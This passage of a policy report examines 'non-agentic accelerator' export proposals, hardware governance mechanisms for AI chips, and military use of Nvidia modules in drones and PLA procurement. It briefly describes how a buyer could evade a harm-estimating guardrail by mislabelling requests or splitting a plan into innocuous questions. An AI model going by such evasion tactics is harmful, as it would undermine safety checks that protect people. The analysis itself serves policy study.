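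An exporter worries that a buyer will deliberately give a model goals, which the theorem does not address because it deals with goals that a model acquires by accident. Bengio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Their 2026 guarantee excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. In their design, any agency a system needs is meant to come from the software around the model.

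Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little work. An army could write a program that lists ten routes for a convoy and uses the predictor to estimate the probability of arriving by dawn on each. The program would send the convoy along the route with the highest probability and update the estimates as reports came in. The goal comes from a few lines of code in the program, not from the predictor. A more accurate predictor would make the combined system a better agent.

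The designers propose a guardrail that estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A sealed chip that included the guardrail along with the model would be considerably better than one with the model alone. But a buyer could describe the army trucks as delivery vans, or split the plan into questions that each add little to the odds of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave such adversarial questions for later work.

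Certifying a model by its training also has practical problems. Bengio and colleagues note that outside tests of a model's behaviour can hardly establish whether its training was consequence-invariant, so an exporter would need trustworthy training records. Even with such records, nearly all of today's chatbots would fail certification. Their developers train them first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the second stage as a source of goal-directedness.

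### Five hard cases

The definitions are easier to judge on particular systems:

| System | Usual aim of its training or design | One use | With an outside program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model | Match known protein shapes | Predicts a shape | Searches for new proteins |
| Chatbot | Predict text, then earn high ratings | Answers a message | Directs almost any task that text can describe |
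| Coding assistant | Predict code, then pass tests | Writes a program | Writes, runs and corrects programs |
| Image recogniser | Match labels on pictures | Locates an object | Steers a camera, robot or weapon |
| Route planner | Minimise time or distance | Gives a route | Redirects vehicles as conditions change |

The protein-folding model is the clearest candidate for a workload to run on a non-agentic accelerator. A program could use it in a loop, changing a protein slightly, predicting the new shape and keeping the changes that help. This might matter for biological weapons, but no loop would enable the model to plan a battle or break into a network.

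Chatbots and coding assistants are the AI tools most useful to civilians and the easiest to turn into agents. Aguirre expects people to combine AI tools into larger systems that keep a human in charge, but people can also combine the same tools into systems with no human in charge.

The image recogniser in the attack drone described earlier also counts as non-agentic by the standard in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, because an ordinary image classifier has no goals. If its developer makes some types of object count double in training, it has a preference, but the drone is about as dangerous as before. A route planner prefers short routes to long ones, much as a chess program prefers winning to losing, so a ban on goal-directed software would stop a delivery company's route planner but allow the drone's image recogniser. Blocking the planner on a chip would also be pointless,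 since ordinary processors have been planning routes for decades.

### What a chip could enforce

A chip could enforce rules about things it can measure, such as which model its owner has loaded, how much text the model produces and how fast, and which other chips are connected to it. One such rule, which Scher and Thiergart consider promising, would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but not for joining a large training run.

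This works because training moves far more data than sending text to users. A thousand users receiving 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, need 200 kilobytes a second. One uncompressed set of corrections for a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes, which would take about eight days to send at that speed. A chip can therefore help separate training from inference without any information about the owner's purpose. Chatbots and agents differ much less in volume, since both exchange modest amounts of text, and a 20-token instruction is the same size as a 20-token remark. A limit on volume would reduce the number of agents a buyer could run, but also the number of chatbot users it could serve.

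The strictest workable version of the proposal would let exported chips run only an approved list of narrow models, such as ones that predict protein shapes, forecast the weather or look for tumours in scans. The exporter could leave a tank recogniser off the list because of what it recognises, without having to decide whether it is an agent. These limits would stop the buyer from running a general-purpose planner on the chip, but they would also block chatbots and coding assistants, despite hopes that civilians could keep them.

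## How could a seller limit what a chip does abroad?

A seller could build a chip that connects to only a few other chips, or that works only until a licence runs out, only in an approved place, or only with approved models. The last limit comes closest to a non-agentic accelerator, since the others would restrict an agent and a translation program equally. All four depend on hardware that the buyer keeps and can take apart, which is a serious weakness when the buyer is a state. The seller could instead keep the chips at home and rent out access to them, but foreign customers would lose some privacy and independence.

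### The US government's request for limited chips

The closest thing to official interest in the idea is a request in the October 2023 chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited proposals for technical features that would stop an AI chip from working with large numbers of others to train large "dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. BIS could then exempt chips with such a feature from the controls. It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, estimates of the time and cost of bringing them to market, and evidence that customers would buy them.

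This is the same bargain ank later proposed, in which the seller gets easier exports in return for limiting the chip. But BIS wanted to limit the size of training runs, and its example would still have allowed small or medium ones. The request did not mention agents, and none of BIS's main chip rules since then has created the exemption.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed two designs in 2024. *Fixed Set* restricts which chips can exchange data quickly, and *Offline Licensing* slows a chip down when its licence expires. CNAS (2024) uses the term *hardware-enabled mechanisms* for features like these, which are built into data-centre AI hardware for security and governance purposes.

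Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews RAND's designs and rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings most relevant to exported chips are these:

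| Mechanism | What it separates | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on links between chips | Large clusters from small ones | Speculative inside the chip, near-term for outside equipment |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Licensed use from unlicensed use | Requires R&D |
| Proof of which workload a chip is running | Approved models from others | Requires R&D |
| Secure processor that checks each job | Depends on the rules it applies | Requires R&D |
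| Location checks | Approved places from other places | Near-term in software |
| Refusing cloud customers | Accepted customers from refused ones | Currently deployable |

### Limits on links between chips

In BIS's example, a manufacturer would sell up to 256 accelerators as a set, with fast links between them. Data could cross the set's boundary at no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each chip would hold a secret key in a tamper-resistant part of its circuitry and use it to sign messages to the others. A chip would open a fast link only after receiving a valid signature. RAND's Fixed Set follows the same plan.

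That limit is 400 times slower than the links of Nvidia's A800, but it applies only at the boundary.

If someone used several sets together to train a model with 70 billion parameters, each exchange of corrections would be 140 gigabytes. That exchange would take 0.16 seconds over an H100's ordinary links and 140 seconds at the limit. With the limit, 100,000 training steps would leave the chips waiting for 162 days in total.

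The limit would barely affect agents. A set of 256 H100s could hold 64 copies of a model, at four chips per copy. If each copy served 50 agents at 20 tokens a second each, the 3,200 agents together would send about 256 kilobytes a second, or one four-thousandth of what the limit allows. The mechanism therefore separates large training runs from small ones, but an army could still run thousands of agents on a compliant product.

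Link limits nonetheless appear in five of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*. Kill switches appear in four and offline licensing in three.

The limits may also be losing their effect on training. Developers have found methods that exchange corrections less often, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If the sets in the example exchanged corrections once every 500 steps, the 162 days of waiting would shrink to about eight hours. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent the largest training runs without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

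### Licences that run out

An expiring licence works like prepaid credit. A typical design has four steps:

1. The chip counts its operations and subtracts them from an allowance.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs the number with its secret key and grants a new allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds the allowance.

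The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip does not need a permanent internet connection, because someone could carry the files in and out by hand. This partly answers the objection that a chip tied to a server would not work in a classified system, although the authority could still shut the system down by refusing to renew the licence.

The allowance can be any size. An H100 running at full speed for 30 days performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, so a licence for that amount would last the chip a month in a busy data centre and much longer in one that is mostly idle.

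In RAND's design, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its computing performance. If the cut applied only to arithmetic, it would have little effect on a single agent. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read a 70-billion-parameter model from memory for each token, and the arithmetic would take only 14 milliseconds even at 1% speed. So the model would write as fast as before, though it would take about 14 seconds to process a new 1,000-token report instead of 0.14. Training, or serving many users at once, would become too slow to be practical. The chip would have to slow its memory as well, or switch off, to stop agents too.

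A stronger design spreads off-switches across the chip. According to Ansari, the engineer James Petrie proposes thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential circuit. Each block checks licences independently and disables its circuit if its allowance reaches zero, so that the chip produces errors and becomes useless. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An intruder would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but no single protective case encloses them all.

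Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but making such a lock resist tampering by the chip's owner is much harder. According to one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and wide coverage would come between 2032 and 2034.

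A licence separates customers in good standing from everyone else, but it could still serve the proposal's purpose indirectly. If inspectors or spies found that an army was running agents on exported chips, the exporter could stop renewing the chips' licences. The evidence would have to come from outside the chip, and the penalty would also affect any hospital that shared the data centre.

The exporter might prefer a chip that slows down only for forbidden work, but the chip would then have to detect that work. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If the error rate were the same for permitted and forbidden work, the chips would wrongly slow about 50 of every 1,000 permitted jobs. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Agents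 would probably be harder to detect than training, which has a much more distinctive pattern.

### Chips that run only approved models

To enforce an allow-list, the exporter would reduce each approved model to a *hash*, a short number that changes completely if even one parameter changes, and sign the hash with a secret key. When the owner loaded a model, the chip would compute the hash of the model in memory and start only if the exporter's signature matched. At 10 gigabytes a second, checking a 140-gigabyte model would take 14 seconds each time someone loaded it.

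The chip would also have to prevent changes to the parameters after the check, which rules out small adaptations as well as full training. A hospital that wanted to adapt an approved model to its own records would have to do so on another chip and then ask the exporter to sign the result.

Some of the necessary technology already exists. The H100 can prove what it is running by using secret keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip at the factory, and it accepts only signed firmware. Nvidia offers these features mainly so that cloud customers can protect their data from the company that owns the hardware. An exporter would use them to enforce rules against the owner, who has much more time and opportunity to interfere. Ansari adds that the present features do not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, such as running a 140-gigabyte model on H100s.

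The exporter could sign individual operations, the small programs that the CPU sends to the accelerator, instead of whole models. This would restrict the buyer less, because they could build an agent, and even much of a training program, from operations approved for a chatbot.

A more flexible design seals the accelerator in an enclosure with a second processor, which all instructions and data must pass through. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) call this a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, in *Interim Report*. The second processor, called the *guarantee processor*, applies the current rules before it lets a job run. It could count operations, check a model's hash, require a licence or restrict which other chips the accelerator may contact. If its sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its keys and can disable the chip permanently by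 blowing microscopic fuses.

FlexHEG could enforce nearly any rule based on the data entering and leaving the chip. Its advantage over a fixed limit is that the exporter could add a model to the list of permitted models, or remove one that turned out to be dangerous. But this flexibility would not let the guarantee processor track what happens to a chatbot's answer after it leaves the enclosure.

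Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years. No one has published a figure for how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator. It would have to encrypt and check all the data crossing the accelerator's links, which on an H100 can reach 900 gigabytes a second.

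The strictest allow-list contains one model, whose parameters the factory builds into the chip's circuits so that the owner cannot load a different one. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced such a chip in early 2026, with Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B built in. The chip still accepts small add-on sets of parameters that adapt the model to new tasks, and an exporter would want to remove that feature.

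Large models are difficult to build this way. A model with 70 billion parameters at four bits each has 280 billion bits. Even at one transistor per bit, the parameters alone would need three and a half times as many transistors as an H100 has. The chip also goes out of date with its model, and because even a three-month lag is considered significant in this field, customers would need to replace the chip often.

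A fixed chip containing a tumour detector would be about as close to a non-agentic accelerator as anyone could build, but one containing a chatbot would suit agents well, because it can produce text very quickly without fetching parameters from separate memory. Scher and Thiergart still include inference-only chips, and others restricted to selected AI activities, among the technologies that engineers should start developing early, because they are concerned about large training runs, for which such chips would be useless.

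### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are the mechanism closest to becoming law. A server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

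The measurement works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a chip belongs in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city receives the chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending it a message. The signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. The nearest Chinese city is more than 1,500 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the server should repeat the test and use the shortest time.

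According to one study that Ansari cites, setting up and maintaining several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, a tiny fraction of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

However, a location check gets no response from a chip that is switched off. Such checks might not have settled the dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips, because neither boxed chips nor smuggled ones would have responded. A successful check also doesn't identify who is using the chip or what it is running, so an approved data centre in Malaysia could rent its chips to a foreign army and still pass every check.

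The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

By 9 December 2026 Congress was on track to pass the Chip Security Act within days as part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of B200-generation chips to China for at least 18 months.

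The committee's March version lets the Commerce Department choose among several *chip security mechanisms*, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Commerce could satisfy the law without requiring any change to the chip. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short notice. The objection is sound, but the quoted wording would not stop Commerce from making the audits unannounced.

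Chipmakers and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

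Other evidence also supports Foster. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. But Google cooperates with that tracking, while a smuggler would try to defeat it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that trade associations want proof at global scale before deployment, which only deployment could provide.

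*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that a draft of the Act did not say how officials would verify a chip's location if someone compromised its secure part, or what they would do about owners who faked location signals. The draft also left stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, for a later feasibility study. None of the options in the Act concerns what software a chip runs.

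### When the owner is a state

An ordinary company that breaks the lock on a chip risks losing its warranty and its supply of new chips, and perhaps being prosecuted. A state risks less, and it has laboratories, specialists and time, as well as control of the building, the power supply and the network. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the secure areas of commercial processors, including Intel's, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. If a weakness is in circuits that nobody can update, the manufacturer has to replace the chips.

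Ansari thinks the aim should be chips that reveal tampering, rather than tamper-proof chips. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material to detect and report diversion. This is a sensible standard for a treaty between states that admit inspectors and would lose something if caught. It offers very little for ank's test case, North Korea, because inspectors would probably not be there to see the evidence of tampering, and the country is already under nearly every sanction a seller could threaten.

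Even an imperfect lock could make large-scale misuse slow. Suppose a laboratory team can try to unlock one chip a day and destroys half of them in the process. Ten teams would need 55 years to unlock 100,000 chips for a large training run, but less than two months to unlock 256, enough for the 3,200 agents in the earlier example. Physical protection is therefore much more useful for limiting a foreign state's total computing power than for keeping agents from its army altogether. A flaw in the lock's software would be worse, because finding it once could be enough to unlock every chip.

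Finding the unlocked chips would also be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, detecting hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but 256 chips would fit in an ordinary building.

Treaty verification, meaning checks that each side can trust, may be more achievable than a lock that works against the owner's will. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. It is much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where it expects severe political obstacles.

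### Renting access instead of selling chips

A seller can keep the chips at home and let foreign users send requests over the internet and receive the results. The seller then does not need to protect the chips from the customer. Distance matters little for text, since a signal in optical fibre covers a 20,000-kilometre round trip in about a tenth of a second. Ansari rates this kind of control as deployable now, because cloud companies already identify customers, record how many chips they use and suspend accounts.

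How much the owner can observe depends on what it rents out. A customer who rents whole machines can load any model, and the owner sees mainly who the customer is, the number of chips, their power use and their network traffic. In the same 2023 rule that requested limited chips, BIS asked cloud companies how they would tell whether a customer was developing a large dual-use model, which suggests that officials did not think the answer was obvious.

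A customer who rents access to a model, as most users of commercial chatbots do, gives the model's owner much more information than a chip buyer gives the seller. The owner can read the requests and compare them over weeks and across accounts. If one account sent 9,000 short requests an hour, the owner could ask why and suspend the account unless the explanation was convincing. A careful army could spread its agent over many accounts, perhaps under the names of private firms. But the owner's investigators can ask new questions and change the rules overnight, which a seller can't do with a sealed chip. Renting out access comes closer to separating agentic from non-agentic use than anything the seller could build into exported hardware.

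The same visibility is the main drawback for customers. A foreign hospital would have to send patients' records to a company under another country's laws, and a foreign ministry could hardly draft its negotiating positions on that company's chips. Encryption inside the chip can hide a customer's data from the owner, but then the owner cannot read the requests to look for agents. In principle, the secure hardware could prove a limited fact, such as which model is running, without revealing the data. That would protect the hospital's privacy, but the owner would have only the limited information available to a sealed chip.

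CNAS warns that without export controls, keeping advanced AI from malicious users could require an intrusive surveillance regime that would harm American competitiveness and democratic values. Reading foreigners' requests to a model would be one form of this surveillance. An owner could make it less intrusive by having software flag suspicious patterns and letting staff read only the flagged requests, but customers would have to trust the owner to follow that rule.

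A country's loss of independence may be harder to reduce. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models almost immediately after the US government's order of June 2026. A country whose hospitals, banks and schools ran on rented AI would always be at risk of a similar cutoff. An exported chip with an expiring licence carries a similar risk, and Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets one government disable their computers. But the country would at least have the hardware, and some time before the licence expired.

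Several governments could share control so that no single one could cut a customer off. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a chosen group. The same rule could govern a shared data centre. Ansari rates the closely related idea of joint cryptographic control over training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government did not respond.

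The exporting country would also have to find space and electricity for the machines. The AI computing power now outside the United States, roughly 5.6 million H100-equivalents, would draw four to seven gigawatts, depending on the chip generation. Close allies could keep buying general-purpose chips, so American companies would not need to house all of it.

For China, the obstacle is current policy, because the November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for chips that will serve large Chinese-owned customers. BIS could use its case-by-case reviews to steer Chinese civilian customers toward monitored access, but it would have to decide which customers were civilian.

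## What computing hardware do autonomous military systems need?

Autonomous weapons need much less computing power than the AI systems that US chip controls were written for. Some Russian drones now choose their own targets using a module less than a tenth as powerful as an H100. Software that helps a command post find targets or plan an operation can run on one or a few servers, and only training large models takes thousands of accelerators. Selling non-agentic accelerators in place of general-purpose ones would therefore hardly affect drones. The effect on planning and cyber agents would depend on how strictly the chip limited them and how many other chips the army had.

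### Inside the weapon

Both armies in Ukraine jam satellite navigation and radio links, so a drone benefits from an onboard computer. The computer can navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, and it can keep steering toward a target after the operator loses contact. With suitable software, it can also choose the target.

Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found Jetson modules in Russian drones. These are small edge computers that the American company Nvidia sells for robots, factory cameras and student projects. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a Russian attack drone called the V2U and found a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin module (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The agency said the drone could search for and select targets autonomously. According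 to dev.ua, the agency thought the drone probably navigated by matching images, because it had only one satellite navigation receiver. Later that month the agency found a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed-136, a long-range drone of Iranian design.

The best evidence that a drone chose its own target comes from the Molniya, another Russian attack drone. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), which draws partly on a New York Times investigation, reports that Russia tested a version with a Jetson Orin in Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. The module was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine its software. They found pictures of the terrain and software trained to recognise particular kinds of object, including parts of petrol stations.

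On 6 July one of these drones headed for a petrol station in the city. The specialists believe its operators had designated an area or target, and the drone then picked out a specific object, probably propane tanks, without human confirmation. Three people died. Russia has not confirmed this account. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) says the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the reporting was false, but withheld a rating because it lacked primary evidence.

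For other weapons, investigators have published much less about the software. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, but its *War&Sanctions* (2026) concludes only that the missile may use AI. Jackson counts nine Nvidia entries, covering seven kinds of drone and missile, among the 6,377 records in the agency's public database of foreign parts. The entries do not show how many weapons carry the modules.

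Some autonomous weapons need no AI model. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which has used simple tracking functions to hunt enemy radars since the late 1980s. Russia has begun fitting some of its Shahed-type drones with radar seekers for the same purpose. The paper also lists 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities. By 2024, 14 of them were deployed, including six of the nine aircraft.

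### How the chip rules treat a drone's computer

OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the missile's module as an Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia advertises this module at 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, assuming the zero-skipping shortcut. Without the shortcut it does 50 trillion, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 50 × 8 = 400. The main US export-control threshold of 4,800 is twelve times the module's score.

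This is plenty for a drone. A medium-sized model in YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, does about 80 billion operations for each picture. At 30 pictures a second, it would need about 2.4 trillion operations a second, or about 5% of what the module can do.

The next table compares three Jetson modules with the H100, using Nvidia's specifications. Memory bandwidth is in gigabytes per second and power in watts.

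| Chip or module | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX, 16 GB | 400 | 8% | 102 | 25 |
| AGX Orin, 64 GB | 1,100 | 23% | 205 | 60 |
| Thor T5000 | 4,140 | 86% | 273 | 130 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 330% | 3,350 | 700 |

Jetson Thor, which Nvidia released in August 2025, is only 14% below the threshold. The rules also set lower thresholds, but these don't apply to Thor because they cover only chips designed or marketed for data centres. Chipmaking machines cannot print a single die much larger than 860 square millimetres, so Thor's performance density must be at least 4.8. A data-centre chip with the same performance and density would be on the control list.

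Thor can run a language model as well as recognise images. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up 35 of its 128 gigabytes of memory. The module could produce up to 7.8 tokens a second, so a 20-token instruction would take about 2.6 seconds. That is slow, but an army could put a planning agent in a vehicle without using any accelerator that the rules cover.

The exporter could extend the restriction to edge chips, but Russia's experience suggests this would be hard to enforce. US sanctions on Russia cover ordinary electronics as well as powerful accelerators, and Nvidia stopped selling there directly in March 2022. Jackson cites a Reuters report that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including some older Jetsons, nevertheless entered Russia through Hong Kong in the last five months of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen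 AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports Nvidia's reply that the Orin modules are consumer-grade products not designed for military use, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. Nvidia has also pointed out that many resellers sell used Jetsons.

### Where drone models are trained

A drone's recogniser has to be trained, but it takes very little training. An exporter therefore could not restrain drones by denying their makers data-centre chips and selling them only sealed chips with an allow-list, which cannot train anything.

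Training on a picture takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it, or 240 billion for the recogniser in the example. If the developer shows it 120,000 pictures, 300 times each, the total is:

240 billion × 120,000 × 300 ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 running at 30% of its top speed would finish about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations in about eight hours. The chip rules do not cover gaming cards with a total processing performance (TPP) just below 4,800, and one of these cards would need one or two days. Training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 700,000 times as many.

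A military developer would rarely train a recogniser from scratch, since anyone can download a trained one and adapt it. Adapting it with 10,000 pictures of tanks, each shown 50 times, would take less than an hour on the gaming card, and even the Orin NX could do it overnight. Collecting and labelling the pictures would probably take much longer.

The estimate is too low for some projects. A developer might train hundreds of versions, use a model that combines vision and language, or have drones learn tactics in millions of simulated battles. Even so, 1,000 full training runs of the simple recogniser would occupy 16 H100s for only three weeks. Large simulations could need far more computing, so a lack of data-centre chips might slow the development of drones that cooperate in swarms without affecting existing kinds.

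### Command posts

A command post receives pictures, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. *Sensor fusion* software combines them, for example by matching a radar track to a satellite picture of the same ship. A *decision support system* then suggests targets or courses of action to an officer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list America's Project Maven and Israel's Lavender as deployed systems of this type.

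Sensor fusion, decision support and language models need more computing power than a drone has. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues that all three require advanced chips, though several applications of computer vision do not. Bresnick is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has studied Chinese military purchasing in detail.

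But an army may need only a few of those chips. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, so it could run the model for a headquarters if only a modest number of people or programs used it at once.

### Intelligentization

The best public evidence of what a rival military wants from autonomous systems comes from China. Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, in three stages. Mechanisation brought in modern machinery, and informatisation added networks and data. The third stage, *intelligentization*, means using AI and other new technology to decide faster and operate more precisely.

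*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to identify submarines by sound, predict political unrest, produce deepfakes or find weaknesses in computer networks. Decision support may especially appeal to the PLA because its leaders distrust their officers' judgement.

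Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and could not tell whether the PLA adopted a system from any of the projects. The requests they studied were public, and secret projects may be quite different.

Later requests are for systems closer to the agents that the non-agentic proposal is meant to deny. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Another request, from March 2025, was for a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

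Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, cite Chinese papers that praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Huawei chips. But other researchers found unstable response times and overaggressive target assignments, and experts at an army academy thought R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles.

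### Requests, contracts, deliveries and use

Before a published request becomes a working system, a supplier has to win the contract, the chips have to arrive, and the unit has to put them to use. Public records cover requests and contract awards fairly well, but deliveries and use poorly.

The largest study specifically of chips is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records. It summarises more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name an accelerator model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These figures count records rather than chips, and some of the records date from before the controls, when the A100 was legal to sell to most Chinese buyers.

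WireScreen's title claims that the PLA acquired the chips, but the public evidence mostly doesn't show that. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the records include agreements by suppliers to deliver chips but do not document final delivery. It would be surprising if none of the chips arrived, given how many restricted chips smugglers have brought into China, but the records don't show what share did.

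Some of the records specify a use. In January 2024, a cyber unit wanted four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a military laboratory requested 16 H100s for research that used two language models to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

Chip purchases by universities are better documented, but they are not necessarily military. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) finds that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Its examples include a contract for four A100s, awarded by a state telecommunications institute, and a tender, not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten gaming cards.

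| Study | Records | Period | Furthest step documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–2024 | Request |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related documents, hundreds of them seeking US hardware | 2023–2026 | Request |
| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of documents naming DeepSeek | About six months of 2025 | Contract |
| WireScreen | More than 3,800, with over 540 naming a chip | 2019–2025 | Contract |
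| C4ADS | Contracts for at least 56 restricted chips | July 2025–January 2026 | Contract, by universities and institutes |

Even the number of DeepSeek documents is uncertain. According to Taiwan News, Reuters found about a dozen tenders that mentioned the company's models in 2025 but could not verify all the ones Cheung and Lau had seen.

WireScreen also found that the controls caused some tenders to fail and suppliers to run short, and that the PLA took about a year to adapt. It then bought through shell companies or asked for Chinese-branded servers with Nvidia chips. The PLA's logistics force also signed a contract worth about $2.8 million to rent GPU time from a commercial provider.

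### What Nvidia and China say

Nvidia denies that the PLA depends on its products. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on at least 100,000 chips, far more than the PLA had requested, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* quotes an earlier reply in which the company said restricted products would be useless to an army that had no support, software or maintenance for them.

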